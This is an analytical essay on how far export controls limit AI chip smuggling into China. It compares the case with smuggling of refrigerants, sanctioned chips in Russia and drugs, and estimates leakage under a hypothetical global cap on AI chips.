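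Many renters could be displaced. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026, and puts Southeast Asia's share of that rental demand at two-thirds. ChinaTalk put rented computing power at about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If renters of 5% of the Southeast Asian portion tried to replace it with smuggled chips, demand for smuggled chips would rise by around 33,000 H100e, nearly a month of smuggling at the 2025 rate.

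Not all of them would buy smuggled chips. Large technology companies would be more likely to rent from independent operators inside China, who would buy the smuggled chips. They could also use Chinese chips. Yicai's insider expects the big internet companies to build new centres with domestic servers next year and accept slower progress and lower returns.

Most renters also still had access to their chips in early December, because data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If the rule turns renters into buyers, rents and server prices inside China should rise again around that date, unless the US government grants many licences. If prices rose only because smuggling had become harder, the timing of the rise would not depend on the February deadline.

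The evidence for a sudden change in November is weaker than the headlines suggest. At the pace of the previous two months, the B300 price would have reached about 21 million yuan by early December, close to the 22 million that sellers were asking. Traders also had plenty of warning. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies had pushed the Commerce Department for months to act on Megaspeed and chip exports. Traders may therefore have already priced in part of the rule's effect.

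The fall in rents is a clearer break because it reversed a year of steady increases, but it was small. A B300 still rented for 58% more than a year earlier, and new orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. With chips this scarce worldwide, American and European buyers can probably absorb a few thousand unwanted ones quickly, so the fall may not last.

One Chinese reseller's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with easy smuggling. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) reports that the reseller was offering the servers to Russian buyers and that the new rule had unsettled it. Shenzhen sellers were asking five or six times the US price, so the reseller would seem to have had a strong reason to send its servers to China. Perhaps it could not get them there, or could not find anyone who would really pay the Shenzhen price, or it may have been advertising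 to everyone.

### New routes through Europe and Hong Kong

Some smugglers responded by switching to suppliers in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Denmark, and now send the chips to mainland China through Hong Kong, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechSpot. The newspaper's sources said sellers began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025 and had done so more in recent months. The route is probably older, since the newspaper reported in July 2025 that supplies were already arriving through European countries.

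People in the trade said the new routes carry less and are less reliable. These routes also mostly carry individual chips, whereas the Southeast Asian routes could handle complete servers for training AI models. Counting chips therefore understates the loss, because training a large model needs many chips joined by fast links. Loose chips are more useful for running smaller models, which may need only one or two.

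Even the supply of loose chips has not kept up with demand. The RTX 5090, a single card, should be among the easiest products to smuggle this way, but its price in China rose by 150% in five months, or about 20% a month. The price of B300 servers rose at roughly the same rate between June and early December.

The move to Europe suggests that the Southeast Asian routes got worse, because few smugglers would choose loose chips and an unreliable route if they could still get complete servers out of Malaysia. But a price of several million dollars a server could instead have made the European route worth using alongside the old ones. The traders' description of "redirecting" shipments favours the first explanation, but it comes from only a few anonymous people.

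Dealers in Shenzhen say B300s remain easy to get. Ferreira wrote in late November that finding restricted chips there was "simply a matter of asking the right person". Stan describes a vendor who said he also sold to Russians and Iranians, which would mean some of the chips offered in Shenzhen leave China.

Dealers' claims that chips are easy to get are consistent with a shortage, because at a high enough price the few buyers left can nearly always find a seller. In 2025 dealers compared the trade to a seafood market, and servers sold for about 50% over the US price. In late 2026 dealers were still offering servers, but at several times the US price. Smuggling has not stopped, but the price increase shows that chips became much scarcer relative to demand.

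### Did fewer chips arrive in 2026?

The elasticity formula gives a rough idea of how much volume or demand would have had to change to explain the price increases. The table compares a price of 4 million yuan for a B300 server in late 2025 with the 10.3 million yuan in Caijing's September contract and the 22 million that sellers were asking in early December. "Demand" means the number of servers buyers would want if the price had not changed.

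| Elasticity | Fall in volume if demand stayed the same | Growth in demand if volume stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% to 57% | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| −1 | 61% to 82% | 2.6 to 5.5 times |
| −2 | 85% to 97% | 6.6 to 30 times |

Demand almost certainly grew. B300 rents outside China rose by 58% over the year, even though manufacturers kept adding new chips. A data-centre executive told the Financial Times that Chinese technology companies had also placed around two million orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a Blackwell chip that US rules allow Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia had told the companies it was unlikely to ship the chip, so they could not count on it as another legal substitute.

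But the worldwide shortage cannot explain the whole rise. If the Chinese price of a B300 server had risen by the same 58%, it would have reached about 6.3 million yuan. The December asking price was 3.5 times that, and even the September contract price was 1.6 times that. The rest must come from causes particular to China, such as tighter smuggling routes, the absence of legal chips, the loss of rented chips and speculation.

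The most likely explanation for 2026 is that Chinese demand rose while the main smuggling routes carried fewer chips. The 2025 record supports this, because Chinese companies were also short of legal chips in the second half of that year, but the premium stayed low as long as the Southeast Asian routes were open. Growing demand alone would also have given smugglers little reason to redirect shipments to worse routes.

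The total number of chips that arrived was not necessarily lower than in 2025. If buyers are not very sensitive to price and the September contract is a better guide than the December quotes, a 60% increase in demand would explain the price with no fall in volume. If buyers are more sensitive, or the December prices are real, volume must have fallen substantially unless demand grew several times over. Volume may also have fallen only in the second half of the year, when the price rose fastest.

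Without data on volume, it is also impossible to say how much of the lost Southeast Asian supply the European routes replaced, or whether Nvidia's white list had more effect than the criminal charges. The loan filings that reporters used to find servers in Inner Mongolia and Shanghai could help, because they include dates and serial numbers. If new filings for restricted servers dropped after March 2026 while filings for other equipment continued as usual, that would be much better evidence of a fall in smuggling than Shenzhen price quotes.

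## What other restricted goods show

Governments and economists have tried to measure the volume of illegal trade in several other restricted goods, as well as their prices. Two refrigerants are the closest parallels to a limit on chip supply, because a legal quota or ban made an ordinary product scarce. With Western semiconductors in Russia, the importing government wants the goods. Cocaine and heroin provide the longest test of whether tougher policing raises prices.

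### CFCs in the 1990s

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard coolant in refrigerators and car air conditioners until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, rich countries agreed to give them up first. The European Union prohibited production in 1995, with some exceptions, and the United States followed in 1996, according to a briefing by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London campaign group. Factories in developing countries could keep making CFCs, and their output was growing, according to EIA's *Illegal trade in refrigerants*. Millions of American cars still needed CFCs because their air conditioners could not run on the new gases.

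Minnesota Daily's *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling* reports that CFCs sold for under $2 a pound in India or Mexico and $13 to $20 on the US black market. The black-market price was at least 6.5 times the foreign price, and at least 10 times at the top of the range, compared with a ratio of about 6 for B300 servers in December 2026. Part of the gap came from a US tax on CFCs that smugglers did not pay.

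US officials estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds the year before, and they had confiscated 1.5 million pounds to date. Even if they had seized all of that in a single year, they would have intercepted only about 7%. For a premium of 6.5, the formula allows an interception rate of up to 85%. The 20 million pounds was a guess, but it would have to be more than ten times too high for seizures alone to explain the price. So a premium of 6 on B300 servers does not require large seizures either.

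Estimates of the worldwide illegal trade vary by about a factor of two. Saoshiro's *Black market CFCs move South* cites 20,000 tons a year, or about 20% of global production. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, by EFCTC, the trade body for Europe's refrigerant makers, gives up to 38,000 tons for the mid-1990s and warns that the scale can only be estimated.

Down To Earth's *It comes and it goes* describes a European method for estimating illegal trade in CFCs. Analysts took the sales of the Dehon Group, which had about a third of the region's CFC business, and scaled them up to the whole market. They then subtracted the legal supply and treated the rest as probably illegal. Small errors can greatly change the result. If true sales are 100 tons and legal supply is 80, overestimating sales by 10% raises the apparent illegal trade from 20 tons to 30.

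CFC smuggling shifted to developing countries before it died out. Industrial countries cracked down in the late 1990s, and from 1999 the treaty required developing countries to start cutting back. Saoshiro writes that smuggling then grew in South Asia and other developing regions. It declined in rich countries, but owners there were also scrapping the machines that needed CFCs, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to enforcement. Developing countries had to end their production by 2010, which removed most of the cheap legal supply that smugglers had relied on.

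### HFCs under the European quota

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in much cooling equipment, are powerful greenhouse gases, so since 2015 the EU has limited how much companies may put on its market. Companies receive yearly quotas in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. By 2018 the total had fallen 37% below its baseline, to about 101 million tonnes. Mandatory cuts elsewhere began only in 2019, so smugglers could still buy cheap HFCs outside Europe.

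The European Commission (2020) reported that the HFC quota had no perceptible effect on prices for two years. Importers had built up stocks in 2014, before the rules took effect, which probably delayed the shortage. Prices of common HFCs started to climb in mid-2017 and peaked in early 2018 at 6 to 13 times their original level. A survey reported in Cooling Post's *HFC refrigerants see out 2019 with further price declines* found that equipment makers and service companies were still paying four to six times the earlier price at the end of 2019. The head of a small German cooling firm told DW that the firm bought cheaper cylinders on eBay when the usual ones suddenly cost €700.

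These multiples compare the legal European price before and after the shortage, so they are not quite equivalent to the premium on smuggled chips. An HFC smuggler has to compete with that legal price, but most restricted accelerators have no legal price in China for a smuggler to undercut.

#### How much illegal gas came in

Estimates for 2018 go as high as a third of the quota, but the low end is unknown. In April 2019, EIA used customs data to calculate that companies had put 117.5 million tonnes on the market, 16% more than the quota allowed.

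The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) rejected that figure. EIA had calculated it before companies' reports for 2018 were available, and had assumed EU production of 49.6 million tonnes, but companies later reported 35.3 million. EIA had also left out gas that companies destroyed or kept in stock. Using the reported data, the Commission calculated a total of 100.2 million tonnes, just under the quota.

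But smugglers do not report what they smuggle, so the Commission's total could not have included gas that evaded customs. The total shows only that declared gas stayed within the quota. The Commission accepted that customs evasion was happening but concluded that the available data could not measure it.

The highest estimate came from the refrigerant makers. EFCTC's *Illegal Refrigerant Imports Could Be As Much As One Third* (2020) put the illegal trade at up to 34 million tonnes, or 33% of the quota. Of that total, 19 million tonnes is the amount by which China's recorded exports to the EU exceeded the EU's recorded imports from China. The other 15 million tonnes come from Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours, which had grown suspiciously fast. EFCTC judged that this amount was probably on its way to the EU.

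Oxera, the consultancy that analysed the trade data for EFCTC, acknowledges that trade statistics alone cannot prove or disprove illegal trade. EFCTC also had an interest in the result, since smuggled gas takes sales from legal producers. Cooling Post's *Illegal imports a third of the European F-gas quota* contrasted the new figure with earlier Commission claims that the illegal market was "insignificant".

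The Commission had already examined Chinese export data in 2019 and found reason to doubt that the gap was evidence of smuggling. Smuggling should have risen with prices, but the gap was large in 2016, when HFCs were still cheap and there was little to gain from smuggling them. It disappeared in 2017, when prices were rising, and came back in 2018. Recording errors could also contribute to the gap, because Chinese exporters may not know where a shipment will end up and clerks can easily confuse gases with names like R134a and R143a. Among the neighbours, exports to Turkey and Russia had grown by about 10% a year, which ordinary demand could explain, although Ukraine's growth looked more suspicious.

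The HFC gap therefore did badly on the kind of test suggested earlier for Malaysian and Chinese server records, because it was also large when people had little reason to smuggle. Much of the 2018 discrepancy may still have been smuggling, but the method cannot support an estimate as exact as 33%.

Even so, smuggling did not cancel the quota's effect, though it may have weakened it substantially. If smugglers could have brought in unlimited gas at low cost, they would have driven the European price down close to the price in China. In late 2019, the European price was still several times its old level.

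#### What enforcement did later

Investigators made several large seizures of HFCs in 2020 but few in the first half of 2021, according to EIA's *Europe's most chilling crime*. An effect on prices is hard to find. DG CLIMA's *Price monitoring Q4 2021* (2022), a survey for the Commission's climate department, found that the prices distributors paid for less-warming synthetic alternatives rose by at most about 10% over 2021. If the seizures had removed a large share of the HFC supply, buyers would probably have turned to the alternatives and pushed their prices up further. This is only weak evidence that the seizures didn't remove a large share, because many users had already changed their equipment by then.

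EIA's *More Chilling Than Ever* reported in 2024 that smuggling was still very profitable. Many smugglers were licensed traders who exceeded their quotas, according to *Climate-warming gases being smuggled into Europe, investigation says*, a news report on the same investigation. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding that declared imports matched company reports in 2018. Traders may have changed their methods since then, or they may have used their licences as cover for shipments they never declared as imports.

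The EU's revised rules of 2024 introduced real-time quota checks, which EIA's *Fakes, Frauds and F-Gases* (2026) counts among its "best-in-class" measures. Such checks should catch a licensed importer that has used up its quota, but they don't detect cylinders smuggled across the border in a van.

### Western semiconductors in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU and their allies restricted exports of chips and many other goods to Russia. They later listed 50 types of product, including chips and machine tools, as high priorities because Russia's arms industry depends on them. China did not join the controls.

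#### How much prices rose

Miller's *The Impact of Semiconductor Sanctions on Russia* found that Russia was paying nearly twice as much for semiconductors as before the war. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly 90% of chips used in Russia come from China* gives the underlying prices as $1,411 a kilogram in 2021 and $2,730 in 2023. The European Commission's September 2024 *Statement on the fourth Sanctions Coordinators Forum* put the increase at over 130%.

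Simple before-and-after price comparisons also capture worldwide inflation. *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) therefore also looked at what China charged other customers for the same 34 products. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) compared prices across destinations for each product and country of origin. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) compared what Russia and other importers paid at the same time.

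*Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) uses the most detailed data, records of individual Russian import transactions from 2016 to 2023. It compares Western brands with brands from neutral countries for the same product in the same month.

| Study | Goods | Ratio of prices |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Semiconductors, 2023 against 2021 | 1.9 |
| European Commission | Semiconductors, 2024 against pre-war | Over 2.3 |
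| Simola | Sensitive goods from China: rise for Russia (78%) against rise for other buyers (12%) | 1.6 |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High-priority goods, after against before | 2.2 |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods, Russia against other buyers | About 4 from China in 2025; under 1.5 from all suppliers for most of the war |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | Western brands against neutral brands, all goods | 1.2–1.25 |

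The lowest and highest figures measure different things. When Western firms left Russia, Chinese suppliers faced less competition and could charge more for their own products. Emlinger and Lefebvre think these higher margins explain most of the increase. Chupilkin and colleagues' method excludes them by counting only the extra increase on Western brands. Their 20% to 25% is roughly the cost of getting a Western product through an intermediary, while the larger figures also include the remaining suppliers' higher margins.

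The war also explains only part of the ratio of 4, since Russia was already paying China more than other customers did in 2021. Risinger and Hilgenstock caution that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme values and average across products. Prices per kilogram have a similar weakness, because they rise whenever buyers switch to lighter or more advanced chips. Russia probably paid about double for semiconductors, and much less than that can be attributed to smuggling costs alone.

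#### How much trade recovered

Ito (2026) estimates in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* that the EU's direct exports of high-priority goods to Russia fell by 93%. But by 2023, other suppliers had almost fully replaced the EU's lost trade in all sanctioned goods, mainly with their own products. In Chupilkin and colleagues' data, Western goods sold through neutral countries replaced about a fifth of the lost direct trade in industrial and military-related products, and neutral countries' own brands replaced another 23% to 40%.

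Simola found that Russia's imports of goods on the high-priority list were about 40% lower in early 2023 than two years before, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found that they stayed more than 50% lower for an extended period. Emlinger and Lefebvre sound more pessimistic about the controls, finding that non-sanctioning suppliers fully replaced 73% of strategic products. But they count types of product, so the figure would hardly change if Russia could not replace a few important ones.

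For chips alone, sources disagree about whether exports to Russia rose or fell after the invasion. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, found that the chip exports reported by other countries fell to between a third and a half of their pre-invasion level. Russian customs data show that chip imports rose to about $200 million a month in mid-2023, from between $50 million and $150 million a month before the war, although their weight fell slightly.

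The Russian figures are probably closer to the truth. Exporters risk US sanctions if they report these sales, while Russian importers have much less to hide from their own government. Carnegie Endowment (2023) also cites a tenfold rise in exports of US chips from Hong Kong and China to Russia in 2022, to about $570 million. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) studied the unusual rise in EU and British exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which had to cross Russia on the way. They found that about half of the rise never appeared in those countries' import records.

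If the customs data are right, Russia's chip imports cost about twice as much, but their physical volume barely fell. Russian arms makers needed more chips as the war went on, so the controls may still have kept imports below what they wanted.

New routes took about a year to mature. Neutral traders' share of Western-brand imports and the extra cost of Western brands both started rising in the second month after the sanctions and levelled off in mid-2023. Nearly a quarter of Western-brand imports after the sanctions came through combinations of product, brand and exporting country that were new to the data. Many new importers also entered the market, so it is hard to blame the higher prices on a few dominant Russian firms. The extra cost had not fallen back by the end of 2023, even though the new importers had set up by then.

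Tougher US rules had little visible effect on price. In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate jump in the prices Russia paid China. Miller writes that over 80% of Russia's wartime chip purchases came directly from China, whose government "turned a blind eye". In June 2026 the EU's sanctions envoy saw no sign of that changing, according to Euronews' *China is a very big problem for EU sanctions against Russia* (2026).

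### Cocaine and heroin

According to Caulkins and Reuter, cocaine and heroin became much cheaper in the United States over a period in which a dealer's risk of imprisonment rose fivefold or more. The risk-and-price theory predicts the opposite, that a drug gets more expensive when its sellers face a greater risk of prison.

If compensation for the risk of prison had made up a third of the original price, a fivefold increase in that risk should have raised the price to 2.3 times its old level, with nothing else changed. Either that share was much smaller, or other costs fell sharply, or dealers did not demand full compensation for the risk.

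The national trend doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement on prices. Police tend to do more where drug markets are growing, so high enforcement and low drug prices can appear together even if enforcement raises prices. Comparing places or periods with different levels of arrests, imprisonment or seizures gives better evidence. Pollack and Reuter based their doubts about tougher enforcement on such comparisons, which showed little effect on prices even at the level of the trade that police targeted, let alone on the street. But there were only a few studies, they measured different things and all had serious problems, so the review is better evidence that any effect is modest than that there is none.

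Aziani (2026) gives three reasons why extra enforcement has diminishing returns in Reuter's work. Drugs cost far less near the source than on the street, enforcement hits traffickers more or less at random, like a tax, and traffickers adapt. Felbab-Brown (2014), in *Calibrating Law Enforcement and Its Purpose*, connects the price finding to the destruction of drug crops, which has failed to bankrupt the armed groups funded by them.

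The first reason does not apply to AI servers, which are expensive from the start. But the evidence from drugs, like the estimates from chip-smuggling cases, suggests that the risk of prison adds little to the price, at least for large rings.

### Which goods AI chips resemble

The size of the premium is a poor guide to leakage across these goods, and the features of the goods explain more of it. Russia paid about double for chips and apparently got almost as many by weight as before. European HFC prices were still four to six times their old level in 2019, and illegal imports the year before had been at most about a third of the quota. With CFCs, the premium was above 6 and smugglers traded perhaps a fifth of world production.

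The table uses a weight of roughly 140 kg for an eight-chip server and a typical US wholesale price for cocaine.

| Feature | CFCs | HFCs in the EU | Chips in Russia | Cocaine | AI chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many, some still free to produce | Many outside the quota | Many | Many small ones | Nvidia dominates; TSMC makes most of its chips |
| Value per kilogram | $29–44 | Tens of dollars | $2,700 | About $30,000 | $4,000 at the US price; $23,000 at Shenzhen asking prices |
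| Power and servicing | Ordinary appliances | Ordinary appliances | Little | None | Data centre, cooling and repairs |
| Traceability | Very low | Very low | Brands and batch codes | Very low | Serial numbers |
| Substitutes | New gases, usually in new equipment | Less-warming gases | Some Chinese chips | Few | Some Chinese chips; rented computing |
| Does the importing government want them? | No | No | Yes | No | It tolerates the gray market but limits H200 imports |

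The small number of producers is the best reason to expect less leakage of AI chips. A gas smuggler who loses one supplier can go to another factory, but there is no second source of B300s. Producers' decisions can also matter. Chupilkin and colleagues found that Russian imports fell most for Western brands whose owners had announced a full withdrawal, and least for those whose owners were stalling. This finding makes it more plausible that Nvidia's white list of Asian buyers reduced smuggling.

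Export controls can fail even when a product has few producers, if it then passes through many intermediaries. Four American companies, Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, supplied 61% of Russia's imports of high-priority chips in 2022, according to Kossek and Stewart. Most US chipmakers said they had stopped selling to Russia, but distributors in Hong Kong and China kept the trade going, and new trading firms appeared whenever the United States sanctioned the old ones. AI servers sold through small resellers are vulnerable in the same way, though there are far fewer servers to track.

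AI servers, however, are worth far more per kilogram than smuggled CFCs, which makes them easier to hide. At December 2026 asking prices, the markup on one B300 server equals the markup on about 70 to 110 tonnes of smuggled CFCs, before adjusting for inflation. A smuggler could hide a server among ordinary freight, while 100 tonnes of gas fills several tanker-sized containers. Loose cards are worth even more per kilogram. An H100 plug-in card weighs little more than a kilogram, so even at its legal price it is worth nearly as much per kilogram as cocaine. This may be one reason smugglers can move individual chips along the newer routes through Europe.

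Serial numbers and the need for a data centre help enforcement mainly before a server leaves for China, because US officials cannot freely inspect data centres there and Beijing has shown little interest in removing smuggled chips from them. Serial numbers can still help trace chips afterwards, as when one led from a Shanghai data centre back to a Malaysian buyer. By contrast, an inspector cannot tell smuggled HFCs from quota gas once they are in a refrigerator.

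AI chips are closest to the Russian case in how the destination country treats the trade. CFC, HFC and drug smugglers all had to get past police or customs officers at the destination who wanted to stop them, and much of the trade got through anyway. Smugglers supplying Russia mostly had to worry about enforcement where the goods came from. The match is not exact, because Chinese customs officers have held up H200s since January 2026, but China has not set out to close the gray market.

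Chips also last, unlike drugs and most refrigerant. Smuggled refrigerant eventually leaks out or gets replaced, but a smuggled server can run for years. If smugglers deliver 10,000 servers a year for three years and then stop, their customers still have nearly all 30,000. Cutting the yearly flow therefore takes much longer to reduce the computing power in use than it would to reduce the use of drugs or refrigerant.

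Demand for the refrigerants weakened because drivers scrapped the cars that needed CFCs and many companies switched from HFCs to other gases as prices rose. Chinese demand for AI computing, however, was still growing in late 2026, and domestic chips were not yet an adequate substitute.

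## What this predicts for a global cap on AI chips

Export controls block the sale of AI chips to particular countries but let everyone else keep buying them. A global cap would be an international limit on how many AI chips anyone may make or hold. No such cap exists, so any estimate of how many chips would evade one has to start from current smuggling and work out what a cap would change.

### What a cap would limit

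*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for stopping AI training runs above a set size. Production quotas would limit how many chips factories make, and a worldwide registry would track each chip through every change of owner. The plan also includes chips that stop working after a set number of operations or without a renewed licence, though some of this hardware still needs development.

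*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that governments track high-end chips much as they track uranium, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and making chips report their location. The main aim is to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, but a global cap would need the same inventories.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite two thresholds that recur in regulatory proposals: 10^20 operations a second for a cluster of linked chips, and 10^25 operations in total for a single training run. Governments have so far used these numbers to trigger scrutiny, not bans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that a US executive order used the cluster figure to decide which cloud providers had to report, until the order was revoked in January 2025. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25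 operations. The scenarios below treat both numbers as ceilings.

They also assume a cap of one million H100e a year, which would be severe. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Where leaked chips would come from

Today smugglers can buy from a large legal market. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a front company in Malaysia or Thailand only has to look like one more customer. Under the cap, a year's production would fill about 54,000 eight-chip B200 servers, or about 150 a day. If a new company ordered 600 servers, as one group allegedly tried to do through Thailand, its order would be more than 1% of the year's world output.

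The chips already in use are a much bigger problem. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the stock grew as fast as sales, it would reach around 50 million by the end of 2026, equal to 50 years of production under the cap. Diverting 0.1% of that stock would yield 50,000 H100e. A cap that counted only new chips would not cover most of the chips a smuggler might want.

A100 server prices in China tripled in 2026, which suggests that old chips would also be worth stealing. An owner could report a server as scrapped and then sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that one of the harder problems in chip security is checking that obsolete chips are really out of use.

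Some owners would hide chips before the count began. Importers of HFC refrigerants stockpiled them before the European quota took effect, and chip buyers would have the same reason to stockpile. Later checks for missing chips would not detect those that were never registered. Delay would make this worse, because at recent growth rates the total stock of chips would multiply by about 2.5 during each year of negotiation.

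Smugglers now have to get servers across the Chinese border, but under a global cap they could truck chips from a declared data centre to an undeclared one in the same city without going through customs. Buyers could also be anywhere, and might be governments or companies that wanted more than their allocation.

On the other hand, sellers would have no obvious place to trade as safely as dealers do in Shenzhen today. If most governments enforced the cap, the seller, the carrier and the user would all be breaking the law where they live.

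Buyers would have fewer alternatives to black-market chips, because a worldwide cap would also cover Chinese chips and make rented computing power scarce. So they would respond less to price than Chinese buyers do now, at least until they found ways to do more with fewer chips.

### How a high legal price changes the premium

The premium on chips smuggled into China measures how much more they sell for there than in countries where chips are easier to buy. Under a global cap, the legal price would be high everywhere, so the same premium would mean something different.

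Suppose a server cost $400,000 before the cap, and scarcity raises the legal price to $2 million. A buyer who isn't allowed to own more chips pays $2.5 million on the black market. That is only 1.25 times the legal price, a premium close to the B300's in late 2025, but it is $2.1 million more than the server cost before the cap.

Who gets that money depends on where the server came from. A smuggler who bought it at the legal price gains $500,000 before costs. A factory manager who sells an unrecorded server that cost $400,000 gains $2.1 million. The premium is 1.25 in both cases.

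The premium could even fall below 1. Someone who may lawfully buy a server for $2 million would buy an illegal one only at a discount, because it carries legal risk and lacks repair service. A premium below 1 would therefore not prove that smuggling had stopped.

The ceiling on the interception rate also needs a different baseline, because the formula 1 − 1/premium assumes that smugglers pay the legal price. For a premium of 1.25, the formula gives a ceiling of 20%. But a smuggler who gets servers for $400,000 and sells them for $2.5 million could lose up to 84% of them and still break even.

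Governments could reduce some of the temptation to resell servers by auctioning the capped supply, though auctions would not prevent theft at the factory. A company that had paid $2 million for a server would gain little by reselling it. If governments instead handed out servers at the old price and forbade resale, some recipients would hold servers worth far more to others than to themselves.

### Leakage of 1%, 3% and 10%

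Leakage here means the share of each year's capped chip production that ends up outside declared sites. The table gives the totals for three leakage rates.

| Leakage rate | Leaked per year (H100e) | Leaked after five years (H100e) | Clusters at the 10^20 limit after five years | Time for the first year's leaked chips to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 29 days |
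| 3% | 30,000 | 150,000 | 3 | 10 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 500,000 | 10 | 3 days |

An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a limit of 10^20 operations a second is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. The chip is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which doubles the limit to 100,000 chips and halves the number of clusters in the table.

The last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic and chips that run at 40% of their peak speed. One H100 then needs

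10^25 / (0.4 × 990 × 10^12 × 86,400) ≈ 292,000 days

to perform 10^25 operations, so 10,000 of them need about 29 days.

The ceiling on training runs therefore requires much tighter control than the ceiling on cluster size. At a leakage rate of 1%, it would take five years to collect enough chips for one forbidden cluster, even if they all went to the same buyer, but a forbidden training run of 10^25 operations would be possible within the first year. To prevent that run, total leakage would have to stay below about 800 H100e, or 0.08% of a year's production.

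The table overstates the danger if leaked chips are spread among many buyers. If the largest buyer got a fifth of them, it would have 30,000 H100e after five years at a 3% leak rate, which is below the cluster limit. At a 10% rate, it would have 100,000, enough for two clusters. Dispersed owners would also find it hard to combine their chips for training.

Breakdowns would not change the totals much. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. Smuggled chips would probably fail more often, without spare parts or Nvidia's support. Even if a tenth of them failed every year, a 1% leak would still leave about 41,000 working H100e after five years.

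These are physically small quantities. A 1% leak would be about 540 B200 servers a year, roughly seven times the number that the Taiwanese group allegedly delivered. If prosecutors are right about the Super Micro scheme, which involved 141,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count, one ring of that size could alone push a year's leakage above 10%.

The same leaked chips would also become more useful over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues want experts to revise the thresholds regularly, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If the computing power needed halved every year, 50,000 H100e in the fifth year could do work that would have taken 800,000 in the first.

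### Why today's rates do not carry over

Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about 3% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 and a third of China's. Smuggling looks negligible as a share of the world's total, but its share of China's makes the controls look close to useless. Applying these two shares to the cap would give 30,000 or 330,000 leaked H100e a year.

The worldwide share is only 3% mainly because most chips were never exposed to this kind of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States, much of it to large companies that run their own machines. About 10% went to China, including chips made there. That leaves 18%, or about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, and smugglers moved the equivalent of nearly a fifth of that. The comparison is rough because some smuggled chips came out of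 the United States, but it is a better guide than the 3% figure to how leaky the resale channels were.

The smuggled share of China's computing power depends as much on its other sources of chips as on the amount smuggled. With the same amount of smuggling, the share would have been smaller if China had imported more H20s and larger if its own factories had produced less. Under a cap, a buyer allowed no chips would get 100% of its computing power from smugglers, even if it had only one server.

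The absolute volume of smuggling also can't be carried over to a world with a cap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100e in 2025, which would be 48% of a year's production under the cap. They bought those chips from a world market many times that size. Under the cap, they would have to explain where about half of all new chips had gone.

### Would so few chips be easier to control?

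The best reason to expect low leakage is still that so few companies make the chips. Under a cap, inspectors at a handful of factories could count every chip as it left, giving them a complete count that export enforcers have never had.

Smugglers mostly want Nvidia's products, so the smuggling cases make chip production look more concentrated than it is. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in one quarter, and Chinese manufacturers had supplied the equivalent of about 900,000 H100s by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls practical is getting shorter. A cap would require China to let inspectors into its factories. If China refused, it could make chips openly, and the cap would fail even without any smuggling.

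Serial numbers would also help, but advanced chips carry a cryptographic key that is a better way to verify each chip's identity. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the group put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to mislead inspectors. That trick should fail if inspectors turn on the servers and check the chips' keys, unless the seller can borrow the real chips for the inspection.

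Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 50,000 H100s would draw more than 60 megawatts before cooling. Ansari says infrared images can reveal the heat of undeclared data centres, but notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this method. Software that also examines network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, in tests where nobody was trying to fool it.

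Slower projects would be much harder to detect from their electricity use. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. The 800 H100s that could perform 10^25 operations in a year would need about 1 megawatt, no more than many ordinary factories use. So electricity use is good evidence of a forbidden cluster, but inspectors who relied on it could easily miss a forbidden training run.

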